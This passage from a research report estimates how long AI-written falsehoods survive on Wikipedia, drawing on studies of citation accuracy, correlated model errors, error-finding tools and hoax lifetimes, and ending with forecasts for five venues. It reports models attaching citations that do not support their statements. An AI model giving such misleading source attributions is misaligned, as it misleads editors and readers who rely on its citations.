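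A volunteer's sample had a much lower failure rate, which the researcher thought was closer to Wikipedia's general rate. If 5% of those 78,460 edits cited a source that didn't support them, there would be about 130 such edits a day. It isn't known how many of the edits contained AI text, or how many of the unsupported claims were false.

AI also makes good presentation a less useful clue. *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias* (Bayer and Bri, 2026) describes a conference paper in which participants judged AI edits more neutral and more fluent than human ones.

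A citation is also weak evidence for an AI-generated claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. In another study the paper cites, about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search were not supported by the sources it gave.

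Someone who believes an AI-written error can't later confess to inventing it, as a hoaxer can. This probably has little effect on how long falsehoods last on average, because few hoaxes ended with a confession. It may matter more for the longest-lived falsehoods, since the inventor of Jacob Isaacson settled that case by confessing, after 17 years of editing had not settled it.

An editor who doubts a chatbot's claim may ask a second chatbot, which could repeat the mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two sets of test questions. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set and 60% on the other. These matches were more common between more accurate models.

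*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

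Suppose each of two models misses 30% of false claims. If their mistakes were independent, 9% of false claims would get past both. If the second model instead missed 80% of the claims the first one missed, 24% would get past both, so the second check would add little.

However, the agreement depends on the kind of error. Test questions often include a tempting wrong answer, whereas an invented reference could take countless forms. Topaz and colleagues found that models usually replaced one fake reference with a different one. A second model should therefore be a fairly good check on a made-up reference or birthday, but a poor one on a popular misconception or anything both models look up on the same web page.

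### How well software finds old errors

Software can check a ten-year-old sentence as easily as a new one, so it could reduce the number of falsehoods that last for years because human editors miss them. CLAIRE, the tool used for the estimate that 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact, searches the encyclopedia for passages related to a given fact, rates how likely they are to contradict it, and shows an editor the evidence.

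In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) used CLAIRE to check 700 randomly chosen facts for inconsistencies. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23, a high enough share to make checking its flags worth a volunteer's time. The researchers estimate that 1.6% to 5.0% of the facts in English Wikipedia, or 38 million to 122 million, are inconsistent. They treat this as a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

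Eight experienced editors also tried CLAIRE. They spent half an hour on one article with it and half an hour on another with any other tools they liked, including chatbots. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The researchers had picked articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so the gain on an ordinary article could be different.

CLAIRE performed worse without a person. On a test set of 478 facts, its AUC was 75.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. It mixed up people with the same name and flagged rounded numbers as contradictions. These results used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models should do better. But even a better model needs a second article for comparison. CLAIRE detected that a Wikipedia table dated a French dukedom 23 years too early because another article had the right date.

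A chatbot that searches the web can look for evidence outside Wikipedia. For *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked ChatGPT 5 every day for a month to find an error in that day's featured article. Only 0.1% of articles have this top rating, which requires a review that covers accuracy. ChatGPT found at least one valid error in 28 of the 31 articles. Bayer confirmed 38 of the 56 errors it reported (68%).

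Some of the errors were minor, but several were old. A wrong end date for a Confederate politician's term had lasted almost 13 years. A claim that Angela Lansbury came to own the television series *Murder, She Wrote* dated from 2008. An apparent vandal had changed a skyscraper's floor count in 2020, and Bayer then found another false edit, made from the same internet address, that had lasted more than five years.

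ChatGPT's false alarms included a misreading of page code and a complaint based on an ancient historian, perhaps because ChatGPT couldn't read the modern book that the article cited. In one case ChatGPT correctly identified an error, but the source it cited didn't support its proposed correction. Claims that their cited sources don't support were the main kind of error that Wiki Education found in AI text, and an editor who pasted in the correction would have replaced the original error with one of these.

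Software that checks claims against their cited sources could find that kind of error, but it often can't read the source. In the foundation's trial, it couldn't evaluate almost half of the citations. Some had no link, about a quarter led to sites that blocked the software, and others led to paywalls or pages it couldn't process. A stronger model wouldn't solve most of these problems. At December's rate, checking half of the edits would still cover about 40,000 a month.

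Volunteers have also measured how well such tools judge the sources they can read. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, one volunteer reports that Claude did best, with a specificity of about 70% and less than 15% false positives. Those two rates should add up to 100% under the usual definitions, but they don't, so they can't be used to calculate how many errors the tool would miss. The same volunteer's checking tool had only 14 active users in early 2026.

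Even a perfect tool would create more work than volunteers could handle. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2026) found that about 30% of the claims it examined in the main text of biographies had no support in their publicly accessible sources. Many of those claims are presumably true but poorly cited. The result also suggests that human writers often cite the wrong source, though this happens far less often than in the AI-flagged articles where nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

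Software can also help with the repairs, though someone still has to make the changes. Scientific American describes SIDE, an AI system that finds weak citations and suggests replacements. When researchers showed its results to Wikipedia users, 21% preferred SIDE's citation, 10% preferred the existing one and 39% had no preference.

Removing references to AI-generated news sites could take years, even when volunteers have a list of the sites. According to LaLIST, volunteers on French-language Wikipedia are removing references to 31 such sites during the 31 days of December 2026. Wikipedia cites 2,187 of these sites, so at one a day the job would take six years. Starting with the most-cited sites would remove many of the references much sooner.

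Training can also lead people to check old text. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* describes an exercise in which new participants choose an article containing AI-flagged text by an earlier participant and try to verify that text against the cited source. This should expose some old errors and teach newcomers why chatbot text is risky.

### Are hoaxes a poor guide?

Hoaxers want their inventions to last, and some work to protect them. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's mistake usually does neither, so forecasts based on hoaxes might greatly overestimate how long AI-written errors will last.

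But falsehoods can last for years without anyone defending them. The Jar'Edo Wens article had two sentences and no sources. Some of the errors that Bayer found were honest mistakes, such as a badly worded claim about Lansbury's production company. Citations of retracted papers, which editors mostly added in good faith, took a median of 3.68 years to correct, longer than all but a small fraction of the hoaxes that Kumar and colleagues studied lasted. If deception were the main reason that false content lasts, these accidental errors should have disappeared much faster than hoaxes.

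The objection is stronger for exact rates. The hoax figures should apply best to a whole AI-written article that a new user posts on English Wikipedia about something that doesn't exist. Such an article goes through the same patrol as a hoax, and a search for the subject can expose it. This assumes that patrollers have as much time per page as they did for the hoaxes, and that they don't trust the article more because it is well formatted.

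The hoax figures are a poor guide to how long a false sentence in an old article will last, because it never goes through patrol. Retracted papers and planted mistakes are better evidence for those errors. The detection rate for hoaxes fell as they aged, but it needn't fall if a program rechecks every page once a year.

### Forecasts for five places

These forecasts cover false statements that language models write and people add during 2027. An unsupported statement that turns out to be true doesn't count. The median is the time by which half are gone, and the confidence is the estimated probability that the forecast is right. The ranges are judgements based on the evidence above, because there are no data to calculate them from.

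| Place | Expected lifetime | Confidence | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy English Wikipedia articles (over 1,000 views a day) | Median of one month; range two days to six months | 65% | Editors remove more than half within two days, or fewer than half within six months |
| Obscure English Wikipedia articles (under 10 views a day) | Median of three years for those that survive a week; range one to seven years | 60% | Editors remove more than half of the survivors within a year, or fewer than half within seven |
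| Small language editions | Median of five years for those that survive a week; range two to twelve years | 50% | Editors remove more than half of the survivors within two years, or fewer than half within twelve |
| Rewritten copies on other websites | Median of more than five years after Wikipedia removes the original | 75% | More than half are corrected or offline within five years |
| Trained models without search | As long as the model is in use; widely copied claims recur in new models for at least five years after a public correction | 80% | Models released during those five years rarely repeat claims that earlier models repeated |

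The estimate for busy articles, a median of one month, lies between the results of two experiments. Half of Magnus's errors lasted two days, and about half of Gregory Kohs's lasted more than two months, including some on well-read pages. The much older errors Bayer found are consistent with this estimate, because searching existing text mostly turns up errors that last. Software will probably help busy articles first, since volunteers tend to try new tools on prominent pages. Having many editors may not help by itself, since Shi and colleagues found that it made no detectable difference for retracted papers.

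For obscure articles, the median for retracted papers is a reasonable starting point. AI-written errors should last longer because they have no public notice against them. But half of the hoax articles that survived a day were gone within about a month, and checking software should improve. The estimate of three years is a compromise.

Many claims about obscure subjects are also hard to disprove. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked about 20,000 claims in an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, but the share shown to be false stayed below 2%. The rest couldn't be verified. Some of these may be false, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the model wasn't making more false claims about obscure subjects. Editors can delete an unverifiable claim for lacking a source, but if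 it has a respectable footnote, they may have no evidence against it.

Small editions have fewer people to check each article. Shi and colleagues cite research showing that a few users can gain control of a small edition, which lets misinformation persist. Checking tools also tend to reach these editions last. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026), for example, evaluated its system on the ten editions with the most active users.

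*Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. Small models trained to find claims that need a citation did better than large general-purpose models across 18 languages. Models trained only on English claims also beat the large ones. Small communities could afford to run such software, but it detects missing citations, and AI text usually has citations that don't support it. The forecast could also fail if a community deleted its AI translations in bulk, which would remove true and false statements together. Without survival data from small editions, the evidence justifies at most 50% confidence.

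Copies on other websites should last longest because usually nobody is responsible for checking them. The forecast excludes mirrors that update automatically. If a quarter of the copies were corrected or taken offline within a year of Wikipedia removing the originals, the five-year forecast would look doubtful.

The forecast for trained models has the highest confidence because correcting a web page doesn't change a finished model, and later models can learn the same error, as they did with "vegetative electron microscopy". In a follow-up to the test of ChatGPT on retracted papers, researchers asked ChatGPT 4o-mini about 61 of the papers' claims. About two-thirds of its answers agreed with the claim, and at least one of those claims had been shown to be false more than a decade earlier.

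This forecast covers only claims with many copies. A model may never learn a false sentence that appeared on one little-read page. A chatbot that searches the web may stop repeating a false claim within days of a published correction, as happened in many of Full Fact's tests. But nobody will publish corrections for most AI-written errors on Wikipedia.
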